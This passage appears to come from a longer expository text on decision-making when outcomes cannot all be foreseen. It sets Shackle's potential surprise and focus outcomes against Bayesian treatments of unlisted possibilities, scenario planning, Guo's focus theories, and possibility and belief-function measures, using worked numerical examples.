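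Giving zero surprise to every outcome one hasn't thought of may suit a manager who faces an unfamiliar market, but it would be strange in ordinary life. Most people who press a light switch believe that the light will come on, and they could not believe this if they treated unforeseen outcomes that way.

To keep her belief, the manager has to give the residual some surprise. For any hypothesis H made up of items on her list,

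y(not H) ≤ y(residual),

because the residual is one of the ways in which H could be false. If she wants to believe to degree 3 that the competitor will hold its prices, she must be surprised to at least degree 3 by everything she hasn't thought of. This is a coarser judgement than a probability, but it is a judgement about the same unknown contents, and Shackle's objection was that nobody has a basis for making one.

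She can also set the residual's degree of surprise too high. Suppose she gives the residual 5, then thinks of the competitor buying her supplier and gives that 2. This possibility was already part of the residual, so by the rule for "or" the residual should have had no more than 2. Her belief that the competitor will hold its prices now falls from 3 to 2. She left too little room for the unforeseen, as a Bayesian does who reserves too small a probability for it. Derbyshire claims that new possibilities never disturb the old ones. This holds for degrees of surprise as long as the residual starts at zero, but a residual of zero removes the positive beliefs.

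Shackle also allowed every specific hypothesis to carry some surprise while the residual alone carried zero, as when a person finds each prospect she can name hard to believe and thinks that something else will happen. The American economist Donald Katzner later rebuilt the theory using sets, in a way that made this hard to express. Kwak reports that in Katzner's version the residual is the empty set, the set with no members. Joining the empty set to another set changes nothing, so "closes down or does something else" would be the same set as "closes down" and would get the same degree of surprise, 9, even though "something else" is perfectly possible. It is better to treat the residual as an ordinary member of the list, as Shackle did.

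Neither kind of measure helps anyone find what is missing from a list, although some omissions are avoidable. Feduzi and Runde note that the North American air defence command had considered, and even simulated, the use of airliners as missiles two years before the attacks of September 2001. They recommend a search method adapted from Francis Bacon. A manager starts from the best-supported scenario, supposes that events will turn out worse, and looks for evidence of what could cause that. She then repeats the search, supposing that events will turn out better. Feduzi and Runde rank scenarios by their support without using probabilities, but a Bayesian could carry out the same search before assigning probabilities.

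### Probabilities for the unforeseen

Bayesians have developed several ways to deal with possibilities that nobody has listed. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, add a catch-all to the listed hypotheses and describe it by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. To add a newly proposed theory, they divide the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. The old hypotheses keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

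If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis some probability at the start, then with enough evidence her predictions will come to match those of someone who knew the truth. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's more flexible method lacks this guarantee, because it allows an endless stream of false hypotheses, each tailored to fit the past data. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for evidence that came in before it was proposed.

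Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, deal with a person who has reserved nothing. One of their examples is Columbus, who could take into account drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not the discovery of an unknown continent. They assume that a discovery doesn't change how a person ranks two acts that differ only in the situations she already knew about. Together with the usual conditions for expected utility and an unchanged attitude to known risks, this implies that for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

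P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

Suppose the woman at the urn had given the next ball a probability of 0.6 of being red and 0.4 of being black, and now decides to give yellow 0.1. Red drops to 0.54 and black to 0.36, so red is still one and a half times as probable as black. This is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian learning, which eliminates possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion.

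This answers much of Derbyshire's worry about neglected disasters. If a flood has a probability of 2 per cent and a new possibility takes a tenth of the total, the flood drops to 1.8 per cent, but every other scenario on the old list also loses a tenth of its probability. Officials who ignore everything below 2 per cent would now ignore the flood, but they would do better to lower their threshold than to give up probability.

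Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict how much probability the new possibility will get. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify a person's initial probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but it won't satisfy anyone who shares Shackle's objection that a person has no basis for the number.

The ratios should stay the same only if the discovery gives no information about the old possibilities. A yellow ball might suggest that whoever described the urn was also unreliable about the other colours. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) therefore combines the growth of awareness with ordinary conditioning on evidence, and recovers Karni and Vierø's rule when conditioning changes nothing. Potential surprise needs the same exception. Derbyshire accepts that a person may have to revise her existing degrees of potential surprise if new information affects the reasoning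 behind them.

As for how much to reserve, a person who can't name any new possibility may still have an opinion about whether the next thing she meets will be new. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows which preferences among bets lead to a family of rules for this. If T draws have produced k different kinds of object, the rules give

P(the next is new) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ),

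P(the next is of kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ),

where nⱼ is the number of times that kind j has turned up. A larger θ means that the person expects more novelty from the start. A larger α, which must be below 1, means that past novelties do more to make her expect further ones.

With α = 0 and θ = 1, this is a rule that the British mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. After 99 draws, 60 of them red and 39 black, the woman at the urn gives a new colour a probability of 1/100. If the hundredth ball is yellow, she gives red 60/101, black 39/101, yellow 1/101 and another new colour 1/101. She doesn't have to start again, and the ratio of red to black is still 60 to 39, as Karni and Vierø require. With α = ½, the yellow ball raises her probability of another new colour from 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

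These rules assume that the method of drawing stays the same from one draw to the next. That suits an urn much better than a crucial decision, for which the manager may have no earlier draws at all. But she could record how often her lists leave out the event that turns out to matter most. If that happened in 5 of her last 20 projects, she has some reason to reserve about a quarter of her probability for events she hasn't listed, however different the projects were. A decision unlike any she has made before may still bring more surprises than her record suggests.

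*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a more radical solution by including every reasonable hypothesis from the start. Each hypothesis H receives an initial weight of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A 20-bit hypothesis gets a weight of about one in a million, and a 30-bit hypothesis about one in a billion. No hypothesis is ever new under this scheme, and one tailored to the data gets little weight because its program has to contain the data. No general procedure can calculate K, so the scheme is an ideal rather than a method. It also would not help the manager prepare for a possibility she had never thought of.

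Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, points out that a decision maker who reserves probability for unforeseen events must also judge how well each of her options would turn out if one happened. Analysts often assume that all the options would turn out equally well. The reserved probability then adds the same amount to each option's expected utility, so she would make the same choice whether she reserved 1 per cent or 50.

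Bordley thinks that this assumption is often wrong, and the case of the manufacturer who may enlarge her works (100 for success, −80 for failure) shows why it matters. Suppose that she considers success and failure likely in a ratio of 5 to 4, reserves a probability r for the unforeseen, and values enlarging the works in that event at u, compared with 0 for leaving them alone. The expected utility of enlarging is

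(1 − r) × 20 + r × u.

If u is zero, she should build at any r below 1. If r is 0.1, she should build unless u is below −180, which is more than twice as bad as an ordinary failure. If r is 0.2, the limit is −80, the same as an ordinary failure. So underestimating the reserve can lead her to build when she shouldn't, but only if the unforeseen would hurt her much more after building than if she had left the works alone.

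The same consideration can make a Bayesian seem to have no probabilities. Suppose she gives 0.4 to each of two foreseen outcomes and 0.2 to the unforeseen, and someone offers her a bet on each foreseen outcome, costing 50 cents and paying one euro if that outcome occurs. She will refuse both bets, since each is worth only 40 cents to her.

Bordley suggests setting u by averaging the utilities of the foreseen events that most resemble the unforeseen one. This is sensible when the unforeseen event is a variation on something familiar, such as a strike at a different supplier, but much less so when it is unlike any of the foreseen events. A follower of Shackle can avoid choosing r by giving the residual zero surprise, but she still has to decide how good or bad an outcome she can't describe would be before it can affect her choice.

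## How Shackle turns surprise into a choice

An expected utility calculation includes every listed outcome of an option. Shackle couldn't add degrees of surprise, so in his theory a person judges each option by only two of its outcomes, one good and one bad, and chooses by comparing these pairs.

### From a list of outcomes to a pair

The chooser starts from the neutral outcome, which would leave her as well off as she is now. She measures every other outcome as a gain or loss from that point and gives each a degree of potential surprise. As before, a gain is as surprising as the least surprising way it could come about.

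She then gives each outcome a score, which Shackle called its ascendancy and described as its power to arrest her attention. The score rises with the size x of the gain or loss and falls with its surprise y. It is zero for any outcome she considers impossible, and also for the neutral outcome. Shackle gave no formula beyond these conditions. A simple one that satisfies them, on a surprise scale from 0 to 10, is

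A = size × (1 − y/10).

The gain with the highest ascendancy is the option's focus gain, and the loss with the highest ascendancy is its focus loss.

In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considers an opportunity that requires a $5,000 investment. The most arresting loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and the most arresting gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. The table uses the simple formula and adds six invented outcomes to show how these two could be the most arresting.

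| Outcome | Surprise | Ascendancy |
|---|---|---|
| loses $20,000 | 9 | 2,000 |
| loses $14,000 | 6 | 5,600 |
| **loses $10,000** | 3 | 7,000 |
| loses $4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| gains $8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| **gains $25,000** | 4 | 15,000 |
| gains $40,000 | 7 | 12,000 |
| gains $60,000 | 9 | 6,000 |

In Derbyshire's example, the focus loss is twice the investment, which he doesn't explain. The entrepreneur could lose that much if she were also liable for the business's debts, but Shackle assumed that an investor can lose no more than she puts in. Derbyshire also writes that the entrepreneur believes she can't lose or gain more than the two focus amounts, but in Shackle's theory she can think a larger loss possible and still find it less arresting, as she does with the $14,000 loss in the table.

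Shackle himself treated gains and losses as a continuous range. His typical surprise curve has the shape of a basin, with a flat bottom of perfectly possible outcomes on both sides of the neutral one and sides that climb to the maximum. As the chooser considers larger and larger gains, ascendancy rises at first, because the gains grow while their surprise stays at zero. Then surprise begins to climb, and eventually it pulls ascendancy down. At the peak the two effects cancel out, so that

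dy/dx = −(∂A/∂x) / (∂A/∂y).

With the simple formula, the right-hand side is (10 − y)/x. For a gain of $25,000 at surprise 4, this is 0.24 units of surprise for each extra $1,000. At that point, another $1,000 of gain would add 600 to the ascendancy, and the 0.24 rise in surprise would subtract 600.

### Comparing the pairs

The focus gain and focus loss usually have different degrees of surprise, so the chooser converts each into an equivalent at zero surprise. For the gain, she finds the perfectly possible amount that would hold her attention as strongly as $25,000 does at surprise 4. The simple formula gives $15,000 for the gain and $7,000 for the loss. She can now treat the investment as one where gaining $15,000 and losing $7,000 are both perfectly possible.

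Suppose a second investment could gain her at most $9,000 or lose her at most $3,000, and neither result would surprise her at all. Shackle would plot both investments on a gambler's preference map, with focus losses on one axis and focus gains on the other. Each curve on the map joins pairs of loss and gain that she finds equally attractive. If she wants one dollar of gain for each dollar of loss, the first investment's gain exceeds what she requires by $8,000 and the second's by $6,000, so she takes the first. If she wants two dollars of gain instead, the surpluses are $1,000 and $3,000, so she takes the second.

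Shackle expected each further step of loss to require a larger step of gain than the one before. The map ends at a barrier, where the loss equals everything the investor has available to invest. A large enough gain can make up for a loss at the barrier for a person he called audacious, but no gain can for a cautious person, whose curves get ever steeper as they approach the barrier and never reach it.

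Shackle used the barrier to explain why firms borrow. Suppose a firm puts $5,000 of its own money into a plant and might either lose it all or gain $10,000. If a lender adds another $5,000, secured only on the plant, the firm can build a plant twice as large and might gain close to $20,000, less the interest, but it can still lose only its own $5,000. The firm will keep borrowing until lenders, who bear the extra risk, charge so much interest on the next loan that it would no longer raise the focus gain.

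Shackle also described a cruder method, and he didn't claim that the refined one was more practical. The chooser decides how surprising a loss can be before she stops taking it seriously. She rejects any option that could bring a loss she can't bear at or below that level of surprise, then picks the remaining option with the largest focus gain. Earl (2024), in *G. L. S. Shackle's introspective behavioral economics*, finds elements of two later theories in Shackle's work. The limit on tolerable losses resembles satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people look for an option that is good enough. The neutral outcome resembles the reference point from which people value gains and losses in prospect theory.

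### What the pair leaves out

An urn holds ten numbered balls, and two bets are available on a single draw. Both bets pay $10,000 on ball 1 and lose $10,000 on ball 2. On each of the other eight balls, the first bet pays $9,000 and the second loses $9,000. None of the balls would surprise anyone, so both bets have a focus gain and a focus loss of $10,000. A follower of Shackle must therefore rank them equal, even though the first bet is $18,000 better on eight of the balls and the same on the other two.

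She could break the tie by looking at the remaining outcomes. But if the second bet paid $10,001 on ball 1, there would be no tie, and she would prefer the second bet because of one extra dollar, even though its expected value is a loss of about $7,200 and the first bet's is a gain of $7,200.

The known chances make no difference here, as with the town that picks its mayor by lottery. She would be indifferent between a ticket that wins $100 on ball 1 and a ticket that wins $100 on any of the other nine balls. Shackle can't exclude draws from an urn from his theory, because he counted a single throw of a die as a non-divisible experiment, the kind for which he wanted to replace probability. Managers rarely know their chances this exactly, but they often have good reason to think one result much more likely than another when neither would surprise them.

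A second weakness is that Shackle's conditions on ascendancy allow very different formulas. Here are three, all applied to the entrepreneur's eight outcomes.

| Formula for ascendancy | Focus loss | Focus gain | Equivalents at zero surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| size × (1 − y/10)³ | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 and $8,000 |
| size × (1 − y/10) | $10,000 | $25,000 | $7,000 and $15,000 |
| size² × (1 − y/10) | $14,000 | $40,000 | about $8,900 and $21,900 |

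With the first formula, everyone should prefer the second investment, which offers a larger gain ($9,000) and a smaller loss ($3,000). With the third formula, and the same outcomes and degrees of surprise, even a person who wants two dollars of gain for each dollar of loss should prefer the first investment.

Shackle could rightly reply that ascendancy describes an individual mind, and that expected utility theory also leaves each person's utilities up to her. But Savage's conditions connect her choices to one another, so some sets of choices are inconsistent whatever her utilities are. Shackle's conditions are much looser, so an adviser would seem to have little to point to if a client's ascendancies led her to a foolish choice.

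Even if $20,000 is everything the entrepreneur owns, all three formulas leave that loss out of the comparison because she finds it so surprising. Shackle allowed that a loss might matter at a lower degree of possibility than a gain, and the entrepreneur could adopt a formula that gives ruin an enormous score, but the theory doesn't require this. The focus loss is only the most arresting loss, and the worst case may be far worse. This weakens Derbyshire's argument for using potential surprise in irreversible decisions, which is that it directs attention to the best and worst cases.

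The residual hypothesis also plays no part in the choice, because a person who doesn't know what she would gain or lose from it can't calculate its ascendancy. Shackle considered it an advantage of his measure that it didn't have to account for the residual. But this means a firm comparing an untried technique with a safe loan would not count unforeseen outcomes against either, although the technique exposes it to far more of them.

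The entrepreneur could fill the gap with a guess, say that the unforeseen would cost her $12,000. At zero surprise, this loss has an ascendancy of 12,000, so it replaces the $10,000 loss as her focus loss. A Bayesian who reserved a probability of 1 per cent for the same event would take only $120 off the investment's expected value. The guess about the size of the loss therefore matters far more to Shackle's chooser than to the Bayesian.

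### One decision, one outcome

Shackle defended looking at only two outcomes on the grounds that a decision made once has only one result. He thought a businessman has no use for an average of rival ideas about what will follow, since at most one of them can turn out to be roughly right. He also saw no reason to give weight to any but the best of several good outcomes that are equally possible.

The chooser may get an outcome other than her focus gain or focus loss. In the urn example, eight of the ten balls lead to neither. Nobody receives a focus gain and a focus loss together, just as nobody receives an average. So if expected utility is a poor guide because it isn't one of the things that can happen, a point on the preference map has the same fault. A person who maximises expected utility uses the average to rank her options and doesn't have to believe that it will occur.

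Shackle was more convincing when he complained that a single figure doesn't show how widely the possible results vary. A board that sees only an expected profit of $1 million can't tell whether the firm might go bankrupt. It would learn more from a best and a worst case, and more still from the whole distribution, if someone could supply it.

In another defence, Shackle argued that the future exists for a decision-maker only in her present imagination, and that she chooses in order to have a good state of mind now. On this view the focus gain matters because she enjoys hoping for it, and the focus loss because she dreads it, whatever happens later. This explains why she might ignore less striking outcomes, and it may well describe some entrepreneurs. But it is a poor justification for a government's choice, since the people who live with the result don't benefit from the minister's state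 of mind.

*Making Decisions When Outcomes are Irreducible* (Adra, 2025) defends focus outcomes for processes that nobody can predict without going through every step. One example is the smartphone, whose final form depended on a long series of inventions and redesigns. Adra argues that a person facing such a process can still imagine a few large gains and losses and prepare for them, perhaps using virtual reality. This is sensible advice for someone who can't consider everything, but if she can't foresee the steps, she may also fail to foresee the most important gains and losses. And being unable to calculate a result in advance doesn't prevent her from assigning it a probability. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi can still give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 0.1.

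### Experiments with people

*Shackle's Theory of Decision Making under Uncertainty* reports that Shackle's theory of choice attracted modest interest until the early 1960s and was then neglected. The clearest experimental support is for his rule for combining surprises, not his rule for choosing.

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. In one of their problems, people rated a California earthquake that causes a deadly flood as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Tversky and Kahneman found that the fallacy is more common when one event makes the other more likely. *Conditional probabilities, potential surprise, and the conjunction fallacy* (Fisk and Pidgeon, 1998) confirmed this in two experiments, but found that the link only had to be positive and that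 its strength had no direct effect.

This fits Shackle's rule that a chain of events is as surprising as its most surprising step. Suppose A has a surprise of 6. If B's surprise given A is 2, or even 0, the combination has a surprise of 6. So once A makes B fairly unsurprising, a stronger link changes nothing. But if A makes B very surprising, say 9, the combination has a surprise of 9. The second step should therefore affect people's judgements most when the link is negative, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's account implies the opposite. Fisk and Pidgeon compared the two predictions in 12 scenarios, and the results favoured Shackle's in every one.

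Strictly, the rule predicts a tie between "A and B" and A, so people must be making some further error when they rank the combination higher. The experiments are still good evidence that people combine beliefs roughly as Shackle supposed, but not that they should, because these judgements are mistakes. The experiments also don't show whether people choose by focus gains and losses.

The economists Ford and Ghose came closer to testing choice in *Ellsberg's urns, ambiguity, measures of uncertainty and non-additivity* (1998). They investigated which measures of uncertainty people considered relevant when the chances were unknown. They then analysed the same people's choices between gambles using expected utility, Shackle's theory and a theory of Ford's, and compared the choices with those Daniel Ellsberg had reported.

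Ellsberg's best-known urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No additive probability fits both preferences, since the first makes red more probable than black and the second makes it less probable. Shackle's theory can't fit them either if losing the bet counts as the neutral outcome. All the bets have the same prize, so under his theory a person should prefer the one they would be less surprised to win. The first preference then requires red to be less surprising than black. The second requires "red or yellow" to be more surprising than "black or yellow", which is impossible if red is less surprising than black, because each pair is only as surprising as its less surprising color.

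Ford and Ghose (1998), in *Lottery Designs to Discriminate between Shackle's Theory, Expected Utility Theory and Non-expected Utility Theories*, also worked on lotteries meant to separate the theories. The ten-ball bets would separate them sharply, because anyone who cares about the other eight balls will prefer the first bet, even when the second pays an extra dollar on ball 1.

### Scenario planning

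Shackle thought that his theory had a practical counterpart at Royal Dutch Shell. The company had found forecasting models of little use when trends broke, and in the 1970s it turned to scenario planning, in which managers work out several detailed stories about how the world around the firm might develop. One described an oil crisis before it happened. Derbyshire reports that Shackle wrote to Michael Jefferson, Shell's chief economist, about the "essential unity" between scenario planning and his own ideas.

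Shell deliberately left out probabilities. According to Jefferson, people had paid too much attention to the numbers and had lost interest in futures that seemed improbable but could do great damage. This is a practical reason to leave probabilities out of early planning, whether or not the firm should use them when it makes its decision.

In the version now common, called Intuitive Logics, participants choose an issue and list the forces that affect it. They group these forces into clusters, each with its own outcome, and name two extreme but plausible results for each cluster. Then they take the two clusters that seem most uncertain and most important. They pair each result from one cluster with each result from the other, which gives four combinations, and write a story about each combination.

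The four stories use extremes, as Shackle does. But a focus gain and a focus loss belong to a single option, while the stories describe conditions outside the firm, against which it can test every option. In this respect they are closer to a short list of Savage's states, without the probabilities. The method also has no rule for choosing an option once the stories are finished.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word "plausible" encourages people to consider extremes. They recruited 264 university graduates through an online platform. Each participant studied one diagram of the causes of COVID-19 deaths in England and another of the causes of UK house prices, one simple and the other complex. The researchers supplied the figures for August 2021 (2,989 deaths in the month and a median price of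 £264,244) and asked for a high and a low value for a date six months or a year later. Depending on the group, they asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values. The table gives the average gap between the high and low answers.

| Word in the question | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
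| surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

The result is clear for house prices, where "surprising" produced gaps about two and a half times as wide as "probable" did, but weaker for deaths. With the complex diagram, "surprising" did no better than "plausible". With the simple one, the standard deviation was about 124,000, so a few very large answers probably account for much of the average. The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for deaths. This is a problem for a method that relies on "plausible" to broaden people's thinking.

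Derbyshire and colleagues describe the third group as giving "extreme, yet still probable" values, but the group was asked only for a "probable" high or low value, a milder request. No group had to name a figure with only a 1 per cent chance of being too low, as a forecaster might. So the experiment doesn't show that people who think in probabilities must overlook extremes. It also measured only how wide the ranges were, and a wider range isn't always better.

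### Guo's focus theories

Peijun Guo, a decision theorist at Yokohama National University, has made Shackle's idea of a focus more exact. Guo's one-shot decision theory, published in 2011, is for decisions that a person makes only once. The decision maker gives each state of the world a possibility from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly possible, and gives each option's result in that state a satisfaction from 0 to 1. For each option, the decision maker then picks a single state to focus on, using a rule that suits their attitude. They choose the option with the highest satisfaction at its focus.

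Suppose that an option leads to these results.

| State | Possibility | Satisfaction | Smaller of the two | Larger of satisfaction and (1 − possibility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak demand | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| good demand | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| a craze | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

A hopeful chooser looks for a state that is both possible and satisfying, so she takes the highest number in the fourth column and focuses on good demand. A fearful one looks for a state that is possible and unsatisfying. She takes the lowest number in the last column and focuses on weak demand. They score the option at 0.7 and 0.4. (The optimistic and pessimistic choice rules of possibility theory use the same two formulas.)

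Guo's formulas remove much of the freedom that Shackle left in the ascendancy function. But they require the chooser to put possibility and satisfaction on a common scale, since taking the smaller of the two makes sense only if a possibility of 0.7 is comparable with a satisfaction of 0.7. The problem of ignored outcomes also remains. If another option gave the hopeful chooser the same 0.7 under good demand but only 0.1 under weak demand, she would still focus on good demand and rank the two options equally.

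In Guo's focus theory of choice, published in 2019, the chooser can start from ordinary probabilities and rescale them by dividing each by the largest. Guo applies the theory to several puzzles, including the St Petersburg game. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. Someone who focuses on one of the early tosses will offer only a few dollars. Expected utility can give a similar answer, as Daniel Bernoulli showed in 1738. If the player has no other wealth and her utility is the logarithm of the amount of money she has, the game is worth the same to her as a certain $4.

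A person can therefore base a choice on focus outcomes and still use additive probability. She could also keep Shackle's degrees of surprise and look for a choice rule that uses more than two outcomes.

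## Possibility and necessity measures

A pump has stopped, and a mechanic knows that exactly one of four faults is the cause: a worn seal (a), a blocked valve (b), a burnt-out motor (c) or a cracked casing (d). She grades each fault from 0 to 1, where 1 means nothing she knows counts against it and 0 means she rules it out.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
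| Potential surprise | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The first row is a possibility distribution, written π. The second row shows the same grades on Shackle's scale, with the maximum surprise set at 1. Possibility theory explains more fully than Shackle did where such numbers could come from and how to revise them, but it offers several explanations, which don't always agree.

### From four grades to every statement

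A statement is as possible as the most possible state in which it is true:

Π(A) = the largest π(u) among the states u in A.

The possibility of "b or c" is therefore max{0.6, 0.3} = 0.6. The necessity of a statement measures how certain it is, and equals one minus the possibility of its opposite:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

The opposite of "a or b" is "c or d", which has a possibility of 0.3, so the necessity of "a or b" is 0.7. Necessity is the same as Shackle's degree of belief.

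For necessity, N(A and B) is the smaller of N(A) and N(B), but there is no such simple rule for "or". The necessity of a is 0.4 and that of b is 0, yet that of "a or b" is 0.7. Possibility has no simple rule for "and". The possibility of a is 1 and that of "not a" is 0.6, but they can't both be true, so the possibility of "a and not a" is 0. Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher who defended probability against its rivals, thought possibility theory always gives "A and B" the smaller of the two possibilities. Dubois and Prade replied that the value can be lower, just as it can in probability theory.

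### From vague words to incomplete knowledge

*Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) starts from sentences in ordinary language, such as "John is young". Zadeh represents "young" by a fuzzy set, which gives each age a degree of membership: 1 up to age 20, about 0.7 at 28, 0.5 at 30, and 0 from 40 onwards. He proposes that a person who knows only that John is young should take 0.7 as the possibility that John is 28.

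Zadeh illustrates the difference between possibility and probability with the number of eggs Hans ate for breakfast. Hans can easily eat up to four, so each number from one to four gets a possibility of 1, while six gets 0.6 and eight gets 0.2. But the probability that he eats two is 0.8, and the probabilities of one and three are 0.1 each. Four eggs therefore have a possibility of 1 and a probability of zero. The example fits badly with potential surprise, because anyone who knew Hans's habits would be astonished to hear that he had eaten four. "Possible" here describes what Hans is able to do, whereas the mechanic's grades describe what may be true for all she knows.

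Dubois and Prade built their theory mainly on the second meaning. In *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (2015), they describe a distribution as what someone knows about which state is the actual one. If she knows nothing, every state gets 1. As she learns more, she lowers some of the values, but only as far as her information requires. They call this rule the principle of minimal specificity.

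Suppose the mechanic is certain to degree 0.4 that the fault is the seal, to degree 0.7 that it is the seal or the valve, and to degree 0.9 that it isn't the casing. A statement with certainty α limits the possibility of each state it excludes to 1 − α and leaves the others at 1. To combine the statements, she takes the smallest value for each state.

| What she is certain of | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
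| "a", to degree 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "a or b", to degree 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "a, b or c", to degree 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All three together | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

None of this involves a vague word, but Spohn complains that possibility theory grew out of a "serious intuitive confusion" between vagueness and uncertainty. A person may be unsure whether to call Konstanz a town or a city, but more facts about Konstanz would not help, because the words have no sharp boundary. The mechanic's uncertainty is different, because opening the pump would resolve it.

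Dubois and Prade had made nearly the same distinction decades earlier, in their reply to Cheeseman. If someone knows that John is 30, then "John is young" is true to degree 0.5, and she has nothing left to find out. If she knows only that John is young, he still has a definite age, so "John is 30" is either true or false, and 0.5 is the degree to which it is possible. She could find out which from his birth certificate.

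They also explain why one number can serve both purposes. Suppose that people disagree about where youth ends, and that half of them would call a man of 30 young. Then 0.5 is the probability that a speaker would call John young if he were 30. For a hearer who is told that John is young and knows nothing else about his age, 0.5 is also a reasonable measure of how well 30 fits what she was told. This shows that the theory is not confused, but the explanation relies on a particular account of vague words, and some applications have no such account.

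Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, forecasts winter ozone in Utah's Uinta Basin, where pollution builds up over deep snow in calm air. A wind of one metre per second might count as "calm" to degree 0.8, and rules based on expert knowledge turn such degrees into possibilities for ozone levels. Lawson recommends these forecasts to cautious users, arguing that possibility is an upper bound on probability. But the degree to which a breeze counts as calm doesn't limit how often ozone reaches a dangerous level. Someone would have to compare the forecasts with records before treating them as bounds, so Spohn's warning applies.

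### Which probabilities the grades permit

The mechanic can treat her possibilities as upper probabilities and her necessities as lower ones. Her distribution then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely every P for which P(A) ≤ Π(A) whatever the statement A. In her case three limits are enough:

P(d) ≤ 0.1,

P(c or d) ≤ 0.3,

P(b, c or d) ≤ 0.6.

| a | b | c | d | Permitted? |
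|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | yes, and it reaches all three limits |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no, the casing has more than 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | no, "c or d" has 0.4 |

Among the permitted distributions, the highest probability of "b or c" is 0.6 and the lowest probability of "a or b" is 0.7. These equal the possibility of "b or c" and the necessity of "a or b" calculated earlier.

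The match depends on her three certainties being nested. The sets "a", "a or b" and "a, b or c" form a chain in which each contains the one before, like intervals that widen around a best guess. To find the upper probability of a statement, she takes the widest set in the chain that excludes it entirely and subtracts that set's certainty from 1. Only "a" excludes "b or c", so the upper probability of "b or c" is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Adding the motor to the valve doesn't change this value, because the valve is nearer the centre and already determines which sets exclude the pair. The upper probability of an "or" statement is therefore the larger of the two upper probabilities.

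The rule fails without a chain. Suppose the mechanic knows only that "a or b" and "b or c" each have a probability of at least 0.5. Then neither a nor c can have a probability above 0.5, but "a or c" can have a probability of 1, if a and c have 0.5 each.

The restriction to chains also limits what she can express. For every statement, either its possibility is 1 or its necessity is 0. She can't report that the probability of a worn seal lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because a necessity of 0.4 requires a possibility of 1. She also can't represent a fair coin, for the same reason as with the mayoral lottery.

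### Belief functions

A more general theory removes this limit. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced its mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in 1976. A person divides a total weight of 1 among sets of states instead of single states. The weight on a set measures the evidence that supports that set without supporting any smaller set within it. The belief in a set A is the total weight on sets inside A, and the plausibility of A is the total weight on sets that overlap A.

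The pump distribution corresponds to these weights:

| Set | Weight |
|---|---|
| a | 0.4 |
| a or b | 0.3 |
| a, b or c | 0.2 |
| a, b, c or d | 0.1 |

The belief in "a or b" is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the plausibility of "b or c" is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The weight of 0.3 on "a or b" is the probability that the evidence narrows the fault down to those two without distinguishing between them, not the probability of "a or b".

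If all the weight lies on single states, belief and plausibility are equal and form an ordinary probability distribution. If the sets that carry weight are nested, belief is a necessity measure and plausibility is a possibility measure. Belief functions can therefore represent the fair coin, the ignorant traveller, and mixtures of the two.

Combining two possibility measures with Dempster's rule doesn't always produce another possibility measure. Suppose two independent witnesses are each reliable with probability 0.5, and an unreliable one tells the mechanic nothing. One reports that the fault is a or b, the other that it is b or c. Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities and puts a weight of 0.25 on each of "b", "a or b", "b or c" and the whole list of faults. Neither "a or b" nor "b or c" contains the other, so the sets no longer form a chain and the result is not a possibility measure.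 The plausibility of a and of c is 0.5 each, but that of "a or c" is 0.75, where a possibility measure would give 0.5. To keep using a possibility measure, the mechanic has to approximate the result.

### Keeping only the order

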